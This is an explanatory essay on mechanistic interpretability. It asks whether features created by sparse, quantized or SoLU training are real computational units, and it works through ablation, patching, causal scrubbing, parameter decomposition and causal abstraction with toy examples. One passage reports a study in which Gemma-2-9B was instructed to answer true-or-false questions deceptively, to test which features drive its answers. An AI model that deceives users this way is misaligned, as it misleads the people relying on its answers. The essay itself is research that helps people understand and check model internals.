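# Whether features built in by sparse or quantized training are a network's true computational units

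## What it means for a feature to be a true computational unit

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by describing its internal computation. Most researchers in the field study networks after training. A smaller group changes the training itself so that the network runs with few active neurons, few nonzero weights or a fixed list of permitted internal codes. They hope this will produce parts that people can understand, and it often does. Whether the network computes with those parts is a separate question, and it is hard to state without carefully defining "feature" and "unit".

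### Neurons, the residual stream and superposition

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights learned in training, then applies a simple function to each result. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number the layer outputs is the activation of one neuron.

Language models mostly use the transformer design, in which layers do not simply hand their output to the next layer. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one transformer layer as two additions:

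h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attn, the attention module, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. Whatever the two modules add, h remains a term in the sum, so later layers can read its contents.

Training does not require each neuron to represent one thing, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as city names, date formats and programming tokens. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows how this overlap causes interference. If each feature i has strength xᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length one, and the network stores the sum of the vectors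 xᵢwᵢ, then reading along wᵢ returns xᵢ plus an interference term, the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j.

Superposition works only while few features are active together. For example, five features can be represented by five directions spaced evenly around a plane. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the rest by −0.81. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and 0.31 along its neighbours, so a cut-off at one half removes the false readings. When two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The same cut-off then removes both active features and keeps the inactive one.

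Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them to represent each feature separately. If a shortage of neurons is only one cause of polysemanticity, adding neurons will not reliably make each one represent a single feature.

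### Two routes to readable features

One way to find features is to search for better coordinates after training, without changing the network. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that approximates an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. It is trained to reconstruct the vector closely while using few directions. A transcoder is a similar sparse model that learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

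Good reconstruction does not identify one correct list of directions. Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, and treats an SAE's output as a proposal that still needs testing. The SAE also sits outside the network, which runs exactly the same without it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore worry, in *Sparse Transformer*, that nobody can tell whether the features an SAE finds in a language model are genuine computational units or artifacts of the decomposition.

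The other route is to constrain the network during training and keep the constraint in place afterward. A TopK operation keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Weight sparsity removes most of the connections between neurons. A codebook makes a layer represent its activation with a few vectors from a learned list. Barez and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this work, which is that superposition happens because ordinary architectures allow it, so a designer can try to prevent it. A training-time constraint cannot be removed the way an SAE can, because the network learned to run under it.

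### Three senses of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" for quite different objects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit (a small set of connected parts said to carry out one behaviour). Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, draw a more useful distinction, which turns on what qualifies something as a feature and not on its shape:

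- A representational feature is a direction that an SAE returns after training on a network's activations.
- A computational feature is an active component on which later computation causally depends, given the task and the input.
- A conceptual feature is a property of the data itself, such as "is a noun".

Showing that a representational feature matches a conceptual one, for example that a direction activates on nouns, does not show that the network uses it. Text contains nouns whether or not a given layer does anything with them, and an activation vector carries plenty of information about the text that no later layer uses. Post-hoc work typically shows only the match, but still treats the direction as something the network uses.

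The other two pairs of senses can also agree without the third. An SAE direction can be causally important, so that the representational and computational senses agree, yet correspond to no property of the data that a person would recognise. Or the network may compute with a recognisable concept, so that the computational and conceptual senses agree, while the SAE splits that concept over several directions or misses it. Barez and colleagues combine all three senses by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. It is reasonable to want all three, but under this definition nothing counts as a feature until somebody has done the causal experiment.

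Such experiments do find differences between what can be read from a network's activations and what affects its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. It reports that a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) accurately recovers the count from some final-layer tokens, even though swapping in activations from another input no longer changes the prediction there. Swapping middle-layer tokens does change the prediction, but probes recover little from them.

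Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between the features that encode truth and those that affect answers in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE features twice, once by how closely each aligns with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing sixteen features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing fifty-four flipped 27 percent. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent.

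The gap narrows to 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent on statements not used in the ranking. So the model makes less use of the features the probe ranks highest, but it does still use them, and the result covers only one task at one layer of one model. Still, it shows that a clear readout of a feature is poor evidence that the model uses it.

### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to check by hand shows what goes wrong. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, which the output adds together:

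n1 = x + y

n2 = x − y

output = n1 + n2 = 2x

With x = 3 and y = 1, the neurons are 4 and 2 and the output is 6.

The quantity y is fully present in the hidden layer. Subtracting one neuron from the other gives 2y, so a probe could recover y exactly. Yet y never affects the output. If y is 10, the neurons are 13 and −7, which still add up to 6. One of the principles that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose for the field in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* is to distinguish information that a system represents from information that its computation uses. They take this partly from neuroscience, where experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

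Setting n1 to zero drops the output from 6 to 2, which shows that n1 affects the output but not what the network computes. n1 holds x + y, while the network computes 2x, so a researcher who concluded that the network "computes x + y and uses it" would have the wrong account of what it does. The ablation also creates a dependence on y that the intact network does not have, because the output is now n2 alone, which is x − y.

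Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role for this reason, and they give a biological example. When experimenters suddenly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing is disrupted and later recovers. Sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream, so its effect is larger than the region's own contribution to singing.

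The network computes with the sum of the two neurons, n1 and n2. Adding 1 to both raises the output by 2, while adding 1 to n1 and subtracting 1 from n2 leaves the output unchanged. Neither the sum nor the difference is an individual neuron, but the sum is a computational unit, and the difference has no effect on the output.

Suppose both neurons in the example apply ReLU. With x = 3 and y = 1, ReLU changes nothing because both neurons' values are positive. With x = 1 and y = 3, ReLU changes n2 from −2 to 0, and the output is 4 instead of 2. On such inputs the network computes x + y, so the output depends on y. "The output is 2x" is true only when y lies between −x and x. A computational unit must therefore affect later computation and play the same role across all the inputs that the claim covers.

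### The argument that built-in features are faithful by construction

Training-time constraints promise a way past these difficulties. Mack and colleagues state the argument for their own model, the ParityTransformer, in which every MLP receives its input through a sparse code. It runs as follows:

1. A bottleneck turns the incoming vector into a code with few nonzero entries.
2. The MLP receives a vector rebuilt from that code and nothing else.
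3. Two inputs with the same code must therefore produce the same result in the MLP.
4. So anything the MLP responds to is in the code. In their words, there is "no hidden channel".

With a post-hoc SAE, the argument fails at the second step. The network still computes with the original activation, so later layers can use whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This error can be large. Tiwari and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.21 in the Gemma experiment.

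The argument is valid, but it establishes a fact only about the code as a whole. That fact holds for the two-neuron network, whose output depends only on n1 and n2, yet the code contains y, which the network doesn't use, and n1 is not the quantity the network computes. It also holds inside each MLP of an ordinary dense transformer, where the outgoing weights act only on the hidden neurons. If this exclusive access were enough, every polysemantic neuron in every language model would already be a true unit. The constraint adds a short list of active entries, in the hope that each entry will have a stable role of its own.

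In Korznikov and colleagues' TopK model, the output of an MLP is the sum of K known vectors by design. They treat the claim that each neuron stands for one recognisable thing separately, as a finding they had to check by experiment. There are three gaps between the design and this finding.

**Information may bypass the bottleneck.** In the two equations for a transformer layer, h stays in the sum whatever the MLP does. A bottleneck in front of the MLP restricts what the MLP reads but leaves the residual stream unchanged, so attention can still read the full vector and carry information that the bottleneck excludes to another token. The ParityTransformer is built this way. Mack and colleagues also tried a bottleneck before attention and reached a similar loss, but they found the features qualitatively less interpretable, so they left attention unrestricted. Their guarantee therefore covers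 each MLP's input, not the whole network. Even without a bypass, a soft constraint can leak information if it only shrinks unwanted activations and a later step enlarges them again.

Meaning may lie in combinations of features rather than in single features. For example, if exactly two of the features A, B and C are active at a time, A with B could mean "noun", A with C "date" and B with C "computer code". Each feature would then appear in two unrelated situations, even though the code is sparse and nothing bypasses it. Real layers allow far more combinations. The main model of Korznikov and colleagues activates 8 of 8,192 neurons in each layer, which gives about 5 × 10²⁶ possible active sets. Neuroscientists call this a population code. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded after the researchers excluded every individually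 selective neuron. Sparsity makes combinations smaller and easier to search, but nothing in the architecture prevents a network from using them. The strength of each active feature may also carry information, which a list of active features leaves out.

A feature's human label may not match its role in the network. People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, but later layers may respond to something narrower, or to something that merely coincides with the label in the examples people looked at. In the ParityTransformer, for example, features can take negative values, and Mack and colleagues found that the positive and negative activations of one feature mostly correspond to unrelated concepts. Each signed feature is a single unit in the architecture, so the researchers had to split every feature into two after training to get units with one meaning each. Although these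 features are built into the computation, they also scored below those of post-hoc SAEs on automated interpretability, which measures how well a language model's short description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. Some of the mismatch may be permanent because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network can have stable, reusable concepts for which people have no words.

### Faithful to which network?

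Closing all three gaps would establish whether the features are faithful to the constrained network they are in, but not whether we can learn anything from them about a dense model, an ordinary network trained without the constraint. Much of the interest in constrained networks depends on this second question, because nearly all the networks people use are dense and training with a constraint takes extra compute, a great deal of it in the case of weight sparsity.

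The small example shows that the two questions can have different answers. A network with one hidden neuron, m = x, and output 2m gives the same answers as the linear two-neuron network on every input. A rule that allowed only one hidden neuron would force training towards something like it, and "m carries x, and the output doubles it" would be a complete and faithful account of that network. The same account is false when applied neuron by neuron to the two-neuron network, where neither n1 nor n2 carries x and the hidden layer also holds a quantity, y, that the one-neuron network lacks. However, the sum n1 + n2 equals 2m, so both networks contain the same variable, as a single neuron in one and as a direction across two neurons in the other.

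The general evidence is mixed on how often real networks are related in this helpful way. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which separately trained networks arrive at similar algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. Recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak version. Evidence for the strong version comes mostly from similarity measures, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Both versions concern networks that were free to find their own solution. A constrained network may have settled on a method that a dense network, with every neuron and weight available to it, would have no reason to adopt. Experiments inside the constrained network cannot detect this, so a researcher has to look for the same variable in the dense model.

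## How faithfulness is tested, and how each test can be fooled

In both sparse and dense networks, researchers test whether a part is a computational unit by changing it and measuring the effect on the output. There are several standard ways to do this, and each can provide evidence that an explanation is faithful, but a false explanation can also pass each one.

### Keeping only the circuit, or removing only the circuit

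A sufficiency test ablates everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit can still do the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) scores this by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole network. A necessity test ablates only the circuit and checks whether the network then fails at the task.

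This sounds like proof that the network works by means of the circuit, but it isn't. Suppose a network answers yes or no, and its margin (the score for yes minus the score for no) is the sum of four parts. On an input where yes is correct:

A = 6, B = −4, C = 2, D = −2, margin = 2

On the opposite input, where no is correct, every sign reverses and the margin is −2.

Suppose someone proposes that C is the circuit and that A, B and D are irrelevant. C alone gives a margin of 2, the same as the full network. Without C, the margin is 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, so the network has no answer. C therefore passes both tests, on both inputs. But removing only A changes the margin to −4 + 2 − 2 = −4 and flips the answer, so A is not irrelevant.

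The pair A and B passes too. Together they give 6 − 4 = 2, and without them, C and D cancel. So two circuits with no part in common both pass the sufficiency and necessity tests.

A, B and D each contribute something, although their contributions add up to zero on both inputs. One could defend C on the grounds that the group contributes nothing, but the individual contributions matter once somebody acts on the explanation. For example, if somebody deleted A to remove an unrelated ability from the network, the contributions of B and D would no longer be cancelled.

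The necessity test can also reject parts that the network uses. If two parts each compute the right answer and the output is the larger of their values, removing either part leaves the output unchanged.

### What to put in a deleted part's place

Ablating a part means replacing its activation, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of inputs. OpenAI researchers used this method to delete nodes from the weight-sparse transformers they trained. Resampling ablation uses the part's activation on another input, chosen at random.

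A part that always outputs 5 carries no information about the input, but later layers may rely on that 5, so zero ablation can break the network and make the part look important. Mean ablation avoids this because it leaves the 5 in place. But for a part like A, which is always 6 or −6, the mean is 0. A never outputs 0, so later layers may respond to that value in ways they never do in normal operation.

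*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 Redwood Research post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, argues that resampling fits the claim researchers usually want to test, which is that the behaviour does not depend on which input a part received. They rarely mean that the part's activations are literally unused. Resampling removes the dependence on the input while leaving the part with values it normally has. In the four-part network, resampling C gives a margin of 2 half the time and −2 the other half, so the network answers at chance.

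Activation patching also takes an activation from another input, but the researcher chooses the input. Typically they run the network on one input, insert a part's activation from a contrasting one, and measure how far the output moves. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, which documents a set of test scripts, gives a common score:

score = (patched margin − unpatched margin) / (donor margin − unpatched margin)

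Here the unpatched margin comes from the input the network is running on, and the donor margin comes from the input that supplies the activation. If we run the four-part network on the "no" input and patch one part at a time from the "yes" input, A scores 3, B −2, C 1 and D −1. These scores show the problem with C, since A moves the output three times as far. But a researcher looking for the part that restores the margin exactly, with a score of 1, would still pick C. The score also depends on the pair of inputs and the ablation method. Patching parts one at a time misses redundant ones for the same reason the necessity test does.

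### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher has to write the explanation as a small graph and match each of its nodes to a part of the network. Redwood Research's example is a network that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The explanation might be that part P checks the first number, Q checks the second, R combines the two results, and S is irrelevant. If that is right, two kinds of replacement should leave the behaviour unchanged:

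- An important part can take its activation from any input on which its node in the explanation has the same value. P's activation on (5, 6, 7) can come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
- Anything that the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as S or the second number's influence on P, can take its value from any input at all.

In a single run, the algorithm works backwards from the output, making both kinds of replacement wherever it can. The result is a percentage, where 100 is the intact network's performance and 0 is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled.

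A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it is less likely to pass the test. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. An explanation that named three attention heads and described how two of them work recovered 88 percent of performance. Adding a description of the third lowered this to 72 percent. Redwood also studied induction in a two-layer language model, where the model completes a repeated pattern (after "A B … A", it predicts B). The simple account of induction recovered only 35 percent, and adding further pathways raised this to 86 percent.

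Causal scrubbing still accepts C in the four-part network. In Redwood Research's algorithm, all the irrelevant parts that feed into one node take their activations from the same random input. A, B and D add up to zero on either input, so the margin stays at 2. If A, B and D each used a separate random input, three of the eight equally likely combinations would flip the answer. Redwood Research shared the input because the score would otherwise depend on how finely the researcher had divided the network when drawing the graph.

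They list other ways for a false explanation to score well. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. A network may also use a rule of thumb and have separate parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing parts only hurt performance, so an explanation that leaves them out scores higher than it should. Replacing correlated activations independently can also raise the score by reducing noise that was hurting the network.

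In later comments on the post, one author regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the percentages. Buck Shlegeris commented that the main contribution had been negative results. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that researchers had been slow to adopt the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. If he is right about ordinary networks, that is a reason to try training networks that are easier to explain.

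### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to find it. "C decides the answer" predicts both of the original inputs correctly. On a new input where B is −9 and the other parts are unchanged, the margin is 6 − 9 + 2 − 2 = −3, and the prediction fails. New inputs therefore help only if they break the regularity the explanation relies on, which here is that A, B and D cancel.

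Predictions may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Would This Change Your Answer* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents predicted how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. To credit good predictions to an account of a model's internals, a researcher needs to compare them with predictions made without that account.

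### Removing any subset of the irrelevant parts

C passed because the sufficiency test removes A, B and D together and never tries them separately. There are only eight ways to remove some, all or none of them, so we can check every one. These are the margins on the "yes" input:

| Removed | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Right |
| A | −4 | Wrong |
| B | 6 | Right |
| D | 4 | Right |
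| A and B | 0 | None |
| A and D | −2 | Wrong |
| B and D | 8 | Right |
| A, B and D | 2 | Right |

The margin is correct only when all three parts are present or all three are absent.

A stricter test along these lines comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into a sum of many simple pieces and tries to use as few of them as possible on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define a piece as unimportant on an input if it makes no difference how far one ablates it. Every combination of unimportant pieces, each ablated fully, partly or not at all, must leave the output unchanged. In symbols, each piece has an importance g between 0 and 1, and the researcher multiplies the piece by a mask:

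m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, while a piece with g = 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. If C is important and the others are not, the margin in the example becomes

2 + 6a − 4b − 2d

where a, b and d are the masks of A, B and D. The explanation is acceptable only if this stays close to 2 whatever the masks are. If the three masks shrink together from 1 to 0, the margin is 2 all the way. If a shrinks first, it falls to −4. An earlier paper on the approach, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), already required the output to hold along every such path from the intact network to the ablated one.

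A real network has too many mask settings to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues draw masks at random during training. In the four-part example, random masks flip the answer about 19 percent of the time, so a few draws would usually expose the problem. Checking only the average margin would miss it, because the average is still exactly 2.

In a large network, the harmful combinations may be too rare to turn up by chance. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the masks of the unimportant pieces to damage the output as much as possible. In this example, it could switch off A and leave B and D on. They had found that after training without an adversary, some mask settings did much more damage than random ones.

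The subset test is strict in order to rule out an extreme case. Suppose somebody invents a separate piece for every input, built to reproduce the network's output on that input and marked as unimportant on all others. Each piece is sufficient on its own input, but together the pieces are a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network. The sufficiency test accepts this table, but the subset test rejects it because switching on the pieces for other inputs changes the answer. Requiring that unimportant pieces leave the output unchanged also lets researchers combine explanations. If the pieces that matter on each of two inputs are irrelevant on the other, the two sets together should give the right output on both.

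### Why the adversary needs limits

An adversary with complete freedom would reject explanations that most people would accept. For example, C might contribute 2 while a hundred other parts contribute 0.1 or −0.1 each, fifty of each sign, in a meaningless pattern that varies from input to input. Networks in superposition should produce interference of roughly this kind. Removing a random selection of these parts would flip the answer less than once in ten thousand tries. But an adversary that removes exactly the fifty positive ones brings the margin to 2 − 5 = −3, so C fails the test even though the other parts contribute only noise.

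Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks on every input in a batch. Masks chosen to exploit the noise on one input do little on the next, where the signs are different. The false explanation in the four-part network still fails because its error is systematic. Removing A gives −4 on the "yes" input and 4 on the "no" input, so the same masks flip both answers.

How much robustness to require is an open question, and the results of Bushnaq and colleagues show that it is hard to get. They decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which it needs an average of 205 per token. Keeping only those pieces raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12 percent of its training compute. They measured the adversary's effect by the KL divergence between the predictions of the ablated and original models,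 which is zero when the two agree. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. They accept that the decomposition is not robust to a determined adversary, and suggest asking whether it withstands the ablations that someone would actually want to perform.

They are more doubtful about methods such as pruning, which learn a mask and then use that same mask as the ablation. Such a method tests the circuit only with everything else fully removed, and they think the result is very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation. A replication of the OpenAI work on weight-sparse transformers later found unfaithful circuits of this sort.

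### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

So far the parts have been given, and the dispute has been over which ones matter. In an ordinary network, a researcher must also choose what counts as a part, and that choice can determine the result.

The general theory is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for the field, to guard against "just-so" stories unconnected to a model's internals. In the journal version, Geiger (2025) uses the theory to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and SAEs, among other methods.

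For example, take a network that receives two pairs of items and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first computes a variable L, which records whether the left pair matches. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs it on an input where both pairs match, then transplants whatever represents L from an input where the left pair differs. According to the algorithm, the output should change from true to false. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

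Finding whatever represents L is difficult. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that the early methods required researchers to guess, and that a wrong guess could miss real structure. A later method, distributed alignment search, learns the mapping by gradient descent. It normally looks for a linear mapping, in which each variable is a set of directions in activation space.

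Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the restriction to linear mappings. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, for swaps of the kind that researchers use in practice, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
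- In every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation vector, the vector identifies the input. A flexible enough mapping can then compute the algorithm's variables from the vector, let the researcher swap one, and return an activation vector that makes the network output whatever the algorithm requires. Because the mapping computes the variables itself, it hardly matters how the network would have done so.

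Their experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The results went further than the theorem, because non-linear mappings reached an interchange accuracy of 100 percent even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing and so did not satisfy the fifth assumption. This is a strong reason to always run the same test on a random network. On a small network trained for the pair-matching task, L was harder to find in the last layer with linear mappings, but the difference between layers disappeared with non-linear mappings. Part of what the linear mappings had shown about the network therefore depended on the choice of mapping.

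One good reply is that the theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on entirely different names, accuracy was low. But the same kind of mapping did generalise to unseen sentences when the same names could appear in training and testing, so ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the failure. Another reply is that the theorem's assumptions may not hold for some networks. Sutter and colleagues point out cases where a model cannot produce every output.

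The other reply is to allow only linear mappings, to which the theorem does not apply. In the largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to full accuracy only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own ability did. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear representations, but they could not turn it into an argument. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task, so they too may perform part of the task themselves. There is also evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear method could miss those concepts.

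Training-time constraints have an advantage here. If the claim is that each neuron or code in a constrained network is a unit, the mapping is fixed before anyone runs a test, so it can't be adjusted to do the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues call this the identity mapping. It is the simplest mapping, and it generally gave the worst results on the ordinary networks they studied.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

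A network can have more than one explanation even when its parts are fixed, as the four-part network showed. Méloux and colleagues measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Then they tested every possible circuit in it by running the circuit on its own.

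They found 85 circuits with no errors. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with its neurons' activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted the network with perfect interchange accuracy, through a total of 159 mappings. These mappings used groups of neurons directly, without the complex transformations that Sutter and colleagues needed.

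Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Counting only different algorithms would give lower totals. The networks are also toys, and nobody can run the same search on a language model. But they did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

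A pragmatic reply is that having several explanations is harmless if each one lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism, and Wu and colleagues replied in part that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Prediction and control are enough for many purposes, but they don't show whether a feature is the unit the network really uses, because two equally useful explanations can disagree about that.

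Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single one out, and needing one more node than a rival does not seem to make an explanation false. Stricter tests look more promising. The circuit test they used removes everything outside a circuit at once, and both C and the pair A and B pass it. Also removing subsets of those outside parts would reject both, and might reject many of the 85 circuits. In the four-part network, if only the right answer matters and not the exact margin, exactly one minimal circuit survives this stricter test. It consists of A and C, because B and D are the only parts that can be removed in any combination without losing the right answer.

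## Softmax linear units, where some features stayed hidden

If every neuron in a language model stood for one thing, nobody would have to search for a mapping between its activations and its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to get closer to this by changing one function in the MLP. They write in *Softmax Linear Units* that they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model because so many neurons were polysemantic. They suspected that superposition was the cause, and thought it would be easier to avoid during training than to undo afterwards. The change made many neurons easier to interpret, but it also let other features through in activations too small for a reader to notice.

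### Making neurons compete

Transformers of the time often used an activation function called GeLU, roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. GeLU treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the whole list of values in the layer. Softmax gives neuron i a share equal to exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all the neurons, so the shares add up to 1. Because the exponential rises steeply, the largest values take nearly everything. With four neurons:

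SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (3.8, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)

A feature with a neuron to itself keeps almost all of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters. Training should therefore favour giving features their own neurons. But SoLU only shrinks the weaker activations, so the two neurons at 0.02 in the second example are still active.

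Models that used SoLU alone performed like conventional models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage and colleagues closed this gap by adding layer normalization (LayerNorm) right after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's mean activation from every activation and divides the results by their standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like conventional models of 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1 percent.

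### How raters judged the neurons

Elhage and colleagues then compared neurons from these normalized SoLU models with neurons from conventional ones. Some of the authors rated 60 neurons from each kind of model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 passages in which it was strongly active, and they had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

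In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters found a plausible rule for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of conventional ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 42 and 33 percent. This difference, about five neurons out of 60, could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank. They suggest that a larger model's neurons may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or that something about deep models weakens the effect of SoLU.

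A 16-layer model trained with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two models. Normalization alone may therefore account for part of the improvement, although one sample of 60 neurons is weak evidence.

The researchers found many neurons in the SoLU models that they had been unable to find before. Three early neurons responded to the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Another responded to numbers only when they counted people. In a one-layer model, the researchers could check a neuron's effect as well as its label, because its outgoing weights show directly which next tokens it makes more likely. A neuron that was active on base64 text (the random-looking strings common in web addresses) also raised the probability of more such text. This is better evidence than a list of matching passages, though the normalization complicates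 it by making a neuron's effect depend on how active the others are.

A more serious weakness of the rating study is that the raters judged only strong activations. A neuron can respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to many things when it is weakly active. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, and they now think it is a poor guide for designs that favour clean large activations, as SoLU does.

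### What the normalization let through

The raters saw activations from before the normalization, but later layers receive the activations from after it. A layer of four neurons is enough to show the difference:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 4) | (1.96, 0, 0, 1.96) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0.37, 0, 0, 0.37) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 3.79, 0, 0) | (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58) |
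| (1, 4, 0, 1) | (0.04, 3.58, 0, 0.04) | (−0.57, 1.73, −0.60, −0.57) |

In the first row, the mean after SoLU is 0.98. Every activation is 0.98 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.98 and each normalized value is 1 or −1. The second row has a mean and standard deviation of 0.18, so it normalizes to the same values. Someone reading the SoLU activations would see peaks of 1.96 and 0.37 and might ignore the second input as weak. But later layers receive the same values for both inputs, because the normalization has fully restored the signal that SoLU suppressed.

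This follows from a general property of normalization. Multiplying all the activations by the same positive number multiplies their standard deviation by that number too, so it cancels. The denominator of the softmax is one number shared by the whole layer, and therefore

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model trained with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would behave identically. The softmax denominator changes the activations researchers see when they inspect the neurons, but it doesn't affect what the network computes afterward. If a computational unit is something that later computation depends on, then a SoLU activation's size relative to the other neurons qualifies, but its absolute size doesn't.

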